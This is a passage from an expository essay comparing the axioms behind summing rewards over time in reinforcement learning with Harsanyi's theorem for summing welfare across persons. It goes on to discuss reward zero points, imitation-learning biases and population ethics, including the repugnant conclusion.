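Recording the visit in what the agent observes fixes this. Suppose the museum stamps her ticket the first time she comes, and each observation includes the ticket. A museum visit with an unstamped ticket now gets a reward of 10, a visit with a stamped ticket gets 0, and a day in the park gets 1. With γ = 1, the return is 11 for the museum followed by the park and 10 for two days at the museum, as she wanted. The reward depends only on the latest step, because that step now includes whether she has already visited the museum.

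Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer, who may observe more than the agent does, supply the reward. They treat goals that penalise risk in a similar way. A remaining problem is that the axiom covers even impossible sequences of transitions, such as two visits in a row with an unstamped ticket. They suggest a version that would cover only sequences that can occur.

With enough stamps, almost any goal that satisfies the other four axioms will also satisfy the fifth. In the extreme case, each observation contains the entire history, and the fifth axiom no longer rules anything out. The interesting question about a goal is therefore how much of the past the observations must record before its rewards add. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead looks for axioms for preferences that depend on history.

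### Doubts about the axioms

David Abel, who co-authored the theorem, has since written about its limits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward for a goal accepts all five axioms for that goal, and asks whether this is always appropriate.

Their main doubt is about completeness. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values may not be comparable. Happiness and justice may be examples, as may a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Someone who cannot rank the walk and the breakfast need not think them equally good. If she did, she should prefer a slightly longer walk to the breakfast, but often she still cannot rank them. A reward function has to give each a number, so it can express a strict preference or indifference, but not the absence of a ranking.

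They also mention the Allais paradox, a well-known problem for independence. Many people would take a million dollars for certain over a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which pays a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance too. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that how people behave differs from what their goals are. That is a fair answer if the choices are mistakes, but some people still make them after hearing the paradox explained.

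A designer who sets a limit on an average can also break independence. Suppose a courier company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging no more than one late parcel a day. Plan A delivers 10 parcels with 1 late, and plan B delivers 14 with 2 late, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the company will toss a coin each morning, following the chosen plan on heads and plan C, which delivers 6 parcels with none late, on tails. Choosing A now gives an average of 8 parcels, and choosing B gives 10. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that problems with constraints on expected totals do not always fit their account of goals.

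Other doubts concern what the axioms should apply to. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, objects to starting from preferences over histories, because people often judge what happened by what could have happened. Second place, for example, feels different to a runner who nearly won. He prefers to rank prospects, which are all the futures that a policy could produce from a given state. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) discusses entropy bonuses, which are extra rewards for choosing unpredictably. An agent that satisfies independence has no reason to prefer tossing a coin between two equally good actions to taking either one, so such a bonus seems irrational. The paper applies the axiom only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising, so the bonus no longer violates it.

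Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, accept the theorem but describe its assumptions as one choice among several. It is natural to call one policy better than another if its results are better from some point onwards, but someone might also care how long it takes to reach that point.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians had been adding welfare for well over a century before anybody gave a formal argument for it. Bentham told his readers to "sum up the numbers", but he made no attempt to justify summing in particular, as Greaves remarks in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) think that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare also took summing for granted.

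Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered several rankings of the same lotteries. There is one ranking for each person, which orders the lotteries by how good they are for that person, and an overall ranking, which orders them by how good they are all things considered. (Harsanyi himself wrote of individual and social preferences. The version in terms of what is better is Greaves's.) The theorem has three premises:

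1. Each person's ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The overall ranking satisfies them too.
3. Pareto: if two lotteries are equally good for everybody, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

From these it follows that overall utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

A proof for two people takes only a few steps. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a utility scale, and there are three outcomes. In outcome N, both have 0. In outcome A, Ana has 10 and Ben has 0, and in outcome B, Ana has 0 and Ben has 10. Set the overall utility of N to 0, and write 10a and 10b for the overall utilities of A and B. We want to find the overall utility of an outcome X in which Ana has 8 and Ben has 7.

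Consider two lotteries. One gives an even chance of X or N. The other gives a 40 per cent chance of A, a 35 per cent chance of B and a 25 per cent chance of N. Ana's expected utility is 4 in both, and Ben's is 3.5 in both, so each of them finds the lotteries equally good. By the Pareto premise, the lotteries are also equally good overall. The overall ranking has expected utilities of its own, which must therefore be equal:

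½U(X) = (0.4 × 10a) + (0.35 × 10b) = 4a + 3.5b.

Doubling both sides gives U(X) = 8a + 7b. The same method works for any pair of levels, and the general proof does not need the three convenient outcomes. The weights a and b are positive because A and B are each better than N for one person and worse for nobody.

Expected utility is a sum of the utilities of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Pareto premise implies that social welfare is also a sum, taken across persons, because a lottery can trade one person's prospects against another's in any proportion. Harsanyi therefore needed lotteries to show how to combine people's welfare, even though that question seems unrelated to risk.

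The proof doesn't depend on Ana and Ben being people. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves an analogous theorem with several reward functions in place of the individuals. This theorem implies that, outside special cases, no single Markov reward can express the instruction to maximise one reward and use another only to break ties.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto premise still lead to a rule that is close to a weighted sum. This matters in practice because a planner might accept an option that is nearly best for everybody.

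### Equal weights

The theorem does not imply that a and b are equal. Ana's four axioms fix her utility scale only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so one could double all her numbers and halve her weight without changing the overall ranking. Even choosing units that made both weights 1 would not mean that Ana and Ben counted equally, because the premises do not compare a unit of her utility with a unit of his.

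To get from a weighted sum to the utilitarian one, different people's utilities must be on a common scale, which is the assumption of interpersonal comparability, and the overall ranking must be impartial. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states impartiality as a separate condition. In the example, impartiality makes outcome A as good as outcome B, so 10a = 10b and the weights are equal. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but concedes that his premises alone establish only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

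Harsanyi had another argument, which assumes impartiality from the start. He imagined an observer who has to choose between societies, with an equal chance of being each member of the one she chooses. If she follows the four axioms, she will rank societies by her expected utility, which is the average of their members' utilities. Each member's utility gets equal weight because she is equally likely to be any of them. She still has to compare being Ana with being Ben, so this argument also needs a common scale.

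Pitis assumes only the indifference part of the Pareto premise, and this weaker premise allows weights to be zero or negative. He chose it so that the overall ranking could go against a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent.

### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that the overall ranking satisfies independence in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). His objection applies whenever two people have an equal claim to one indivisible good. Suppose a hospital has a single kidney, and Ana and Ben would benefit from it equally. Giving it to Ana yields utilities of 1 and 0, and giving it to Ben yields 0 and 1, so the sum is 1 either way. If the hospital tosses a coin, the expected sum is also 1. On Harsanyi's theory, the toss is no better than giving the kidney to Ana. But most people think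 the toss is fairer, because it gives Ben a chance.

The objection depends on the difference between judging ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is settled, and judging ex post, by what they actually get. The toss is as unequal as the gift ex post, since one person ends up with a kidney and the other without, but it is much more equal ex ante, since each person has an even chance. Independence rules out any preference for the toss, because it implies that if giving the kidney to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, tossing a coin between them is no better than either.

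Harsanyi rejected the objection. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, cites his response from 1975. In its title, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists had a special exemption from Bayesian rationality. He thought they had none, and that people ought to be at least as rational when they decide for others as when they decide for themselves. He could also grant that lotteries are often useful. Drafting soldiers by lot may be better for morale than letting officials pick them, and it is harder to corrupt. But those are differences in the results, and Diamond's point was that the toss seems fairer even when the results are the same.

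The philosopher John Broome gave a better reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), arguing that the results are not the same because a person who loses without having had a chance suffers an unfairness that the loser of a fair toss does not. If this unfairness lowers Ben's welfare by 0.2, the gift to Ana yields 1 and −0.2, for a sum of 0.8, while the toss still has an expected sum of 1. The toss is then better under the theorem, and independence still holds.

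This is the same repair as with the stamped ticket. In both cases, something outside the outcome as first described seemed to affect its value, and the solution was to add it to the description. The repair has a similar drawback here. The axioms apply to every lottery, including the nonsensical one that is certain to produce "Ana gets the kidney after a fair toss". And if we may always add another feature to the outcomes, no choice can violate independence. Broome answered that a feature should count as part of an outcome only if it would be rational to care about it. This seems reasonable for unfairness, but it means that we have to settle what matters to people before the axiom can rule anything out.

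A different objection from equality applies to the Pareto premise. Suppose a coin toss will give one person 10 and the other 0, while a safe policy gives each 5. Each person's expected utility is 5 under both, so the premise implies that the two are equally good. Someone who cares about equality ex post will find the toss unfair, since it is sure to leave one person with nothing, and will prefer the safe policy. In Diamond's case, tossing a coin was the fair option.

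The Pareto premise is also less convincing when people disagree about the probabilities. If Ana and Ben bet their savings on a race because each is 80 per cent sure of winning, the bet looks good to both, though one of them must lose. Pitis notes that the theorem assumes a single set of probabilities for everyone and suggests that the agent doing the adding should use its own best estimates for each person.

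### What the theorem adds up

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem represent each person's ranking of lotteries. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, which might be a different quantity.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a welfare level, and a lottery is better for a person when it has a higher expected square root of that person's welfare. This is a form of caution about risk, because losing some welfare matters more than gaining the same amount.

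| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 25 | 1 | 26 | 6 |
| Outcome Y | 16 | 9 | 25 | 7 |

The utilities in the theorem are the square roots, so with equal weights Harsanyi's sum favours Y, while a utilitarian in the old sense, who adds up welfare, favours X. Somebody could therefore accept every premise of the theorem, and impartiality too, and still reject utilitarianism in the old sense. Ranking outcomes by the sum of square roots is a form of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report Sen's verdict that Harsanyi's theorem was "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense".

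Harsanyi seems not to have seen the problem. He wrote that if a planner always maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare only disguises that she is a utilitarian. Greaves develops this into a better defence. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not pick out a single quantity. People could say which of two lives went better, but their usage left open whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another, so several scales fitted it equally well. Harsanyi chose the scale that lotteries provide. If Greaves is right, the dispute is about what a word like "well-being" means, and Harsanyi did not confuse two quantities.

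In the example, both sides agree that anyone who accepts the premises must rank Y above X. They disagree only about whether a utilitarian can do so. But the classical utilitarians had at least one other scale. Edgeworth's unit was the just perceivable increment of pleasure, which he multiplied by time, not by probability. If welfare means pleasure in those units, Harsanyi's theorem leaves open whether a person's good under risk follows the expected value of welfare or the expected value of its square root.

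Broome went further than Greaves and held that the amounts of people's good get their meaning from judgments about which benefits are worth more, so the total must equal the general good. The philosopher Nebel doubts this and thinks there is probably some independent way of comparing people's well-being. Broome's view removes the gap between utility and welfare, but then knowing that good outcomes have a high total helps us very little in identifying them.

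*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify aligning a language model with the average utility of a population. It infers how this average ranks possible texts by pooling many users' choices between pairs of texts. Harsanyi's utilities represent rankings of lotteries, so the justification also requires the utilities behind these choices to be on the same scale as his.

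### The premises compared

| | Adding over time | Adding over persons |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Bowling and colleagues | Harsanyi |
| Objects of the ranking | Lotteries over histories | Lotteries over outcomes |
| Number of rankings | One, for the goal | One for each person, and an overall one |
| Shared premises | The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | The same four axioms, for every ranking |
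| Extra premise | Temporal indifference | Pareto |
| Result | u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) | A weighted sum of individual utilities |
| Further premises for the utilitarian sum | Does not arise | A common scale, impartiality, and utility that measures welfare |

The premises for time do not imply those for persons. The can-collecting robot's goal satisfies all five axioms, but its reward does not depend on the welfare of anyone in the office. If everyone there would be slightly better off with the robot switched off for an hour, its ranking of histories could still favour leaving it on, so the ranking violates the Pareto premise. A designer could make the ranking satisfy that premise, but the five axioms do not require it.

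The premises for adding across persons do not imply those for adding over time either. An outcome in Harsanyi's theorem can be a whole history of the world, with no division into steps. If Ana and Ben are tourists who each want to see the museum once, the value of a visit depends on whether it is that person's first. This is true of the sum of their utilities as well as of each utility alone, so a utilitarian planner would need to record their visits.

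Pitis shows that the two sums can conflict even when every individual has preferences that a return can represent. In his example, an agent adds up an interest in play and an interest in work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1 and working forever is worth 3, but playing today and working from tomorrow on is worth 0.5 + (0.9 × 3) = 3.2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

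The two interests could also belong to two people. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient. He proves that if people's discount factors can differ, no overall ranking can always satisfy the four axioms and Pareto indifference, give every person some weight, and rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. The problem disappears when the discount factors are equal. When they differ, the robot needs rewards that depend on the past, and Pitis shows that recording one extra number for each person is enough. In the earlier example, such a record would show that the agent had already had its day of play.

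### Broome on separability

Broome's book gives a more general account of what the arguments have in common. Good comes to different people, at different times, and in different states of nature, which are the ways chance might turn out. We can picture people, times and states as the three dimensions of a block and ask whether the parts along each dimension are separable, meaning that the ranking of some parts does not depend on the parts left unchanged. For example, if Chidi's welfare is 3 whatever we do, separability across people means that the choice between two distributions for Ana and Ben would be the same if Chidi's welfare were 30.

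In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that separability and some modest further assumptions are enough for an additive representation, as the essay *Harsanyi's trick* explains. Harsanyi reached separability across people indirectly. Independence makes the states of nature separable, and the Pareto premise, which looks at each person's prospects one at a time, connects those states with people. Bowling and colleagues also begin with independence, then connect states with times through temporal indifference. In both theorems, a further premise extends addition over chances, to people in Harsanyi's case and to times in Bowling's.

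The two arguments differ in that further premise, and even what they share is open to dispute. For states of nature, Broome could appeal to the fact that only one of them will be real. The prize I would have won if the coin had landed heads does not exist alongside the one I got for tails, so it is hard to see how the heads prize could make the tails prize better or worse. The Allais paradox and Diamond's kidney case are the apparent counterexamples, and Broome dealt with both by including a person's disappointment, or the unfairness done to him, in the description of the outcomes.

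The argument about states of nature does not carry over to people, since Ana and Ben both exist, and how well one is doing can affect what the other is due. Broome therefore had to defend separability across people differently. He argued that when inequality is bad, it is bad because it is unfair to the people who have less, so their own welfare figures should already include it. An egalitarian who thinks that inequality makes an outcome worse without making it worse for anybody will reject this argument.

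Times are different again, because all the moments of Ana's life are real and belong to the same life. Earlier moments can therefore change the value of later ones, as the first visit to the museum does. Broome was more doubtful about separability across times, because the good of a life may depend on how its parts fit together. A designer can often get round the problem by stamping the ticket, since a reward only has to produce the right ranking. A philosopher who wants to add up the welfare of moments has to show that each moment has a value of its own, and stamping the ticket does not show this. Someone who accepted that each moment does, and thought that yesterday's dinner had no bearing on the value of today's, could still believe that feeding Ana matters more when Ben has already eaten.

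## Units, zero points and the number of terms

Even if adding is justified, the numbers to be added still have to be determined. Summing reward over time and summing welfare across persons both require terms on a common scale. If the number of terms can vary, the scale also needs a meaningful zero.

### Ana's numbers multiplied by ten

An agent's rewards share a scale because a single rule produces them all. If the can-collecting robot gets 1 for a can in the morning and 1 for a can in the afternoon, the designer's rule makes the two rewards equal. The size of the unit is arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every return by ten and doesn't change which policy is best.

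Two people's welfare levels do not come from one rule. Suppose a town council must choose between plans P and Q, and someone has assigned numbers to Ana's and Ben's welfare under each. The last two rows show the same plans with Ana's numbers multiplied by ten.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 4 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 36 |
| Plan Q | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 30 |
| Plan P, Ana × 10 | 40 | 9 | 49 | 9 | 360 |
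| Plan Q, Ana × 10 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 5 | 300 |

P has the greater total with the original numbers, but Q does with Ana's larger numbers. The larger numbers describe Ana's situation just as well, because they preserve every comparison among her own prospects. A utilitarian therefore has to know how a unit of Ana's welfare compares with a unit of Ben's. Multiplying both people's numbers by ten would have left P with the greater total.

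### Robbins's doubt

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, denied that anybody could know how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, since A and B may each claim to get more. Examining their bloodstreams does not help either, because "that would be a test of blood, not satisfaction".

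Robbins was criticizing a popular argument for redistribution. Each further pound is worth less to a person than the one before, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should increase total satisfaction. Robbins replied that the premise is about what successive pounds are worth to one person, but the conclusion requires a comparison between two people. He imagined a member of a higher caste who claims to get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We might be indignant, he wrote, but "we could not refute him". If Ana made this claim, she would be asking the council to use the last two rows of the table.

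Robbins was happy to assume that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he believed that modern societies that assumed otherwise were unstable. He denied only that the assumption was a scientific finding. In his later comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reprinted in *Economic Science and Political Economy* (1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

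Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, sorts economists by how they responded to Robbins. Some agreed that such comparisons are value judgments but used them in policy anyway, much as Robbins himself did. Others held that comparisons belong to scientific economics. A utilitarian can accept the first view, but then two people who agree that the greatest total is best may still disagree about which total is greatest, and no evidence will settle the matter.

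The second answer seems better than Robbins allowed. By his standard, a doctor has no evidence that a patient with a broken leg is in pain, because an X-ray shows only the bone. We infer other people's pain from the similarity of their bodies, injuries and behaviour to our own. The same evidence counts against a tenfold difference between castes in capacity for happiness, though it doesn't give us exact ratios.

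Exact ratios may not be necessary. Sen (1999) points out in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that we can be confident the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we cannot match everybody's welfare unit by unit. He calls this partial comparability and notes that we can state exactly how inexact a comparison is. In the council's case, suppose one unit of Ana's welfare is worth k units of Ben's. Plan P then has a total of 4k + 9 and plan Q a total of 6k + 5, so P is better whenever k is below 2. Somebody who is sure only that k is between 0.5 and 1.5 can choose P, but somebody who thinks k could be anything from 1 to 10 cannot use the totals to choose.

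### What each rule needs to know

Doubts like Robbins's shaped the theory of collective choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who accepted that comparing people's utilities had no meaning, proved in 1951 that no rule can turn people's separate rankings of three or more options into a consistent overall ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, one of which is that nobody is a dictator. Sen reports that Arrow's result still holds if we also know how large the steps in each person's ranking are, for example that Ana's gain from one change is twice her gain from another, but cannot compare Ana with Ben. He reports that it no longer holds if we know who is better off than whom, even without knowing by how much. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also think that richer information about well-being is the most promising way to escape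 the theorem.

Rules differ in the comparisons they require. To apply maximin, we need to know whether Ana at 4 is worse off than Ben at 5, but not by how much. The sum requires comparing the size of Ana's gain of 2 with that of Ben's loss of 4, but we don't need to know which of them is better off. Rescaling Ana's numbers alone can change the result under either rule. In the table, multiplying them by ten changes the preferred option from P to Q under the sum and from Q to P under maximin.

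The last column of the table shows a third rule, Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash. It ranks outcomes by the product of everybody's welfare or, equivalently, by the geometric mean. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) lists scale invariance among the axioms that support it. Multiplying Ana's numbers by ten multiplies both products by ten, so P stays ahead.

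| Rule | What it compares between people | Changes to the numbers that never alter its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains and losses | Multiplying everybody's numbers by the same positive factor, or adding a constant to one person's |
| Maximin | Levels | Applying the same increasing function to everybody's numbers |
| Nash welfare | Proportional changes | Multiplying each person's numbers by a different positive factor |

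The table assumes that the same people exist in every outcome and, for Nash welfare, that all the numbers are positive. Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a zero point for each person. If we move Ben's zero point by adding 5 to both of his original numbers, P has a product of 4 × 14 = 56 and Q has 6 × 10 = 60, so the ranking reverses. The sum still favours P, by 18 to 16. Nash welfare also treats doubling Ana's welfare as making up for halving Ben's, however small the gain or large the loss might feel to them. If the sizes of gains and losses matter, the rule avoids Robbins's problem by ignoring something important.

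### Exchange rates inside one reward

A single reward often has several components, which its designer has to put on one scale. The can-collecting robot gets 1 for a can and −3 for a rescue, so one rescue cancels the reward from three cans. If the designer also subtracts 1 for each unit of electricity used, the robot may search busily when the unit is a kilowatt-hour and never leave its charger when the unit is a watt-hour.

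Roff objects that giving an agent several objectives provides no principled way to choose among them. She considers the usual methods, such as putting the objectives in strict order or adding them with weights, arbitrary. The problem is harder when the objectives represent different moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) presents algorithms for balancing reward functions whose scales are incomparable and tests them on moral dilemmas.

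Her objection has less force when the components concern only the designer's own purposes. The designer can decide how many cans a rescue is worth, and there is no further fact that the number has to match. But if one component measures Ana's interests and another measures Ben's, the weights imply a comparison between their interests, and the designer has to answer Robbins's objection.

### Adding a constant to every reward

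Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × T to the undiscounted return of an episode with T steps. If all episodes have the same length, every return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. This also holds with discounting, because the addition is then c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹), which still depends only on the length. In a discounted task that never ends, every policy's return changes by c/(1 − γ).

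*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that a constant can still affect how quickly an agent learns. An agent's first estimates of its return are often close to zero. If a constant raises all the true returns above these estimates, untried actions look worse than familiar ones, and the agent keeps choosing those it has tried. Lowering the returns encourages exploration.

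Shifting every reward by a constant can reverse an agent's choice when episodes differ in length. Suppose an agent can choose between an episode of 3 steps with a reward of 4 each and one of 20 steps with a reward of 1 each, and that γ is 1. The returns are 12 and 20, so the agent takes the long episode. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the returns are 9 and 0, and the agent takes the short one. The agent switches when the amount subtracted exceeds 8/17, or about 0.47.

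The zero of a reward scale therefore has a meaning, because it is what the agent gets after the episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which usually has a reward of 0 at every further step. In these terms, the short episode has three rewards of 4 followed by seventeen of 0. Subtracting 1 from all twenty gives a return of −8, against 0 for the long episode, which keeps its lead of 8. The choice reversed in the example because the subtraction left out the seventeen steps after the short episode ended. This is also why the theorem of Bowling and colleagues lets a designer change the unit of a reward but not its zero.

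Setting the value after the end to zero is standard practice, and *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) explains that people treat this zero as meaning "no information". But the zero makes ending the worst possible outcome if all the other rewards are positive, and the best if they are all negative.

Designers can use this deliberately. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task, because when an episode of that task ends, it has usually ended in success. It uses positive rewards for two fixed-length tasks and calls that choice arbitrary. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a grid world where a penalty for every step leads to the same best policy as a reward designed around reaching the goal, because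 episodes can end only at the goal. If episodes can also end elsewhere, a step penalty can do harm.

### Agents that loop and agents that quit

Kostrikov and colleagues found the problem in agents that learn by imitating an expert. In the method they examined, a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

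They then fixed D at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward. They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad position, such as a fall. Staying upright made the episode longer and so earned more reward. That incentive was enough for the agent to reach about a third of the expert's score without having seen the expert, and to do better than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly.

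In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tried constant positive and constant negative rewards on five small grid worlds where the agent has a task to finish. They trained each agent three times and recorded 20 test runs each time.

| Task | What ends the episode | Success, constant positive reward | Success, constant negative reward |
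|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, though only the red one counts | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, though the red one must come first | 0% | 0% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 65% |

A constant reward contains no information about the task, so only the length of the episode can have influenced what the agents learned. The positive constant gave them a reason never to finish. The negative one gave them a reason to leave by the nearest exit, which is a perfect strategy in an empty room and a useless one when the blue door is a way out. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues explain, the agent goes to whichever door is closest, and that door is red about a quarter of the time. (Their training curves show a success rate of 25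 per cent, lower than the 38 per cent in the final tests.)

Even with a perfect discriminator, an agent can get more reward by looping than by finishing. Suppose it gets a reward of R for each step the expert would take and 0 for any other step. When it is one step from the goal, it can finish and get R once, or it can keep taking a useless step followed by one the expert would take, and get R every second step. Jena and colleagues calculate that looping is at least as good as finishing if γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds when γ is at least about 0.62. At a typical γ of 0.99, the loop is worth about fifty times as much as the final step.

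Kostrikov and colleagues' solution was to let the agent learn a reward for the absorbing state instead of fixing it at zero. In Jena and colleagues' tests, a version of this method succeeded only 26 per cent of the time on GoToDoor, because it did not separate good endings from bad ones. Jena and colleagues' reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, and succeeded in 97 per cent of runs. *DERAIL* (2020) offers a simple check for such biases with two tasks, one in which every reward is +1 and one in which every reward is −1. An algorithm that tends to end episodes early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

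Learning from people's choices between stretches of behaviour does not fix the zero point either. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the function that an agent learns this way and then uses as its reward does not change how likely the observed choices are. If episodes vary in length, the constant that training happens to produce can determine whether the agent learns to end them early or prolong them. Researchers can avoid this by making all episodes the same length or by adding steps with zero reward after an episode ends.

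### Three people or twenty

The same figures can describe populations. Suppose one policy leads to a population of 3 people, each with a welfare level of 4, and another leads to a population of 20 people, each with a level of 1. Total utilitarianism, the sum-ranking described so far, favours the larger population by 20 to 12. Average utilitarianism divides the total by the number of people and favours the smaller population by 4 to 1.

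With a fixed population, the total and average views always rank outcomes the same way, because dividing both totals by the same number cannot change which is larger. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) makes this point about search engines and similar systems, which researchers compare by average performance over the same set of users.

Reinforcement learning also uses an average, the average reward per step, which suits tasks that go on indefinitely. Suppose the agent starts a new episode as soon as one ends. In 60 steps, it can earn 240 from twenty short episodes or 60 from three long ones. Ranking by average reward, 4 per step against 1, correctly puts the short episodes first, because the agent can use the time it saves. A smaller population does not make room in this way for more people with a welfare of 4, so the argument for averaging over steps does not carry over to people.

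Ranking the outcomes by average doesn't depend on the zero point. If we subtract 1 from every term, the averages fall to 3 and 0, and the order stays the same. This may count in favor of average utilitarianism, but the view also has strange results. Adding a fourth person with a good life at 3 to the three people at 4 lowers the average to 3.75, so on this view the addition makes things worse even if it harms nobody. If three people live in misery at −10, adding a fourth at −9 raises the average to −9.75, so the addition is an improvement.

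Total utilitarianism avoids both results, but it depends heavily on the zero point. A life at zero adds nothing to the total, and a life barely worth living, slightly above zero, adds a little. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that this view implies that, however large and happy a population is, a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. He called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and any population of more than ten trillion people at 0.1 has a higher total.

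His mere addition paradox reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that welfare should be totalled. If three people are at 4, adding three others at 1, whose lives are worth living and who affect nobody else, does not seem to make things worse. Moving all six to 3 then seems better, since the total, the average and the equality of welfare all rise. So six people at 3 appear to be no worse than three at 4, and by repeating such steps we can arrive at an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Giving up the sum is therefore not enough to avoid this conclusion, and we have to reject some step that looked harmless.

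### Critical levels

Some philosophers and economists still add welfare across persons but change the zero point. On critical-level views, a person with welfare w contributes w − c to the total, so a new life makes an outcome better only if its welfare is above the critical level c. If c is 1, the three people at 4 contribute 9 in total and the twenty people at 1 contribute 0. These totals equal the returns of the two episodes after the designer subtracted 1 from every reward, because both calculations subtract the same constant from every term.

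*Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) describes the difficulty with choosing c, which it takes from the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber. If c is 0, the view is total utilitarianism and implies the repugnant conclusion. If c is positive, it implies the very sadistic conclusion, that for any population of people in misery there is a worse one in which everybody has a life worth living. For example, if c is 2, one person at −10 contributes −12, while twenty people at 1 contribute −20 between them. The view therefore ranks the outcome with one miserable person above the one with twenty people whose lives are all worth living.

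Asheim and Zuber's alternative avoids both conclusions. It ranks people from the worst off to the best off and multiplies each successive person's contribution by a further factor below 1, much as γ does with delay. With a factor of 0.8 and a critical level of 0, three people at welfare 4 add up to 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 = 9.76, while any number of people at welfare 1 add up to less than 5. But the weight of a person's welfare then depends on how many others are worse off, which violates the separability across people that Broome defended.

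### Roff and the repugnant conclusion

Roff thinks that reinforcement learning inherits this problem. She argues that utilitarian counting favours quantity over quality, and that if the best policy counts each individual's interests equally and ignores the quality of their good, it will resemble Parfit's conclusion.

Counting everyone equally is not enough to lead an agent to the repugnant conclusion, since average utilitarianism also counts everyone equally and avoids it. The agent would also need a reward that totals welfare over however many people exist, and actions that affect that number. An agent that advised a government on population policy might meet both conditions, but a chess program meets neither. The risk therefore comes from particular rewards rather than from adding reward over time in general.

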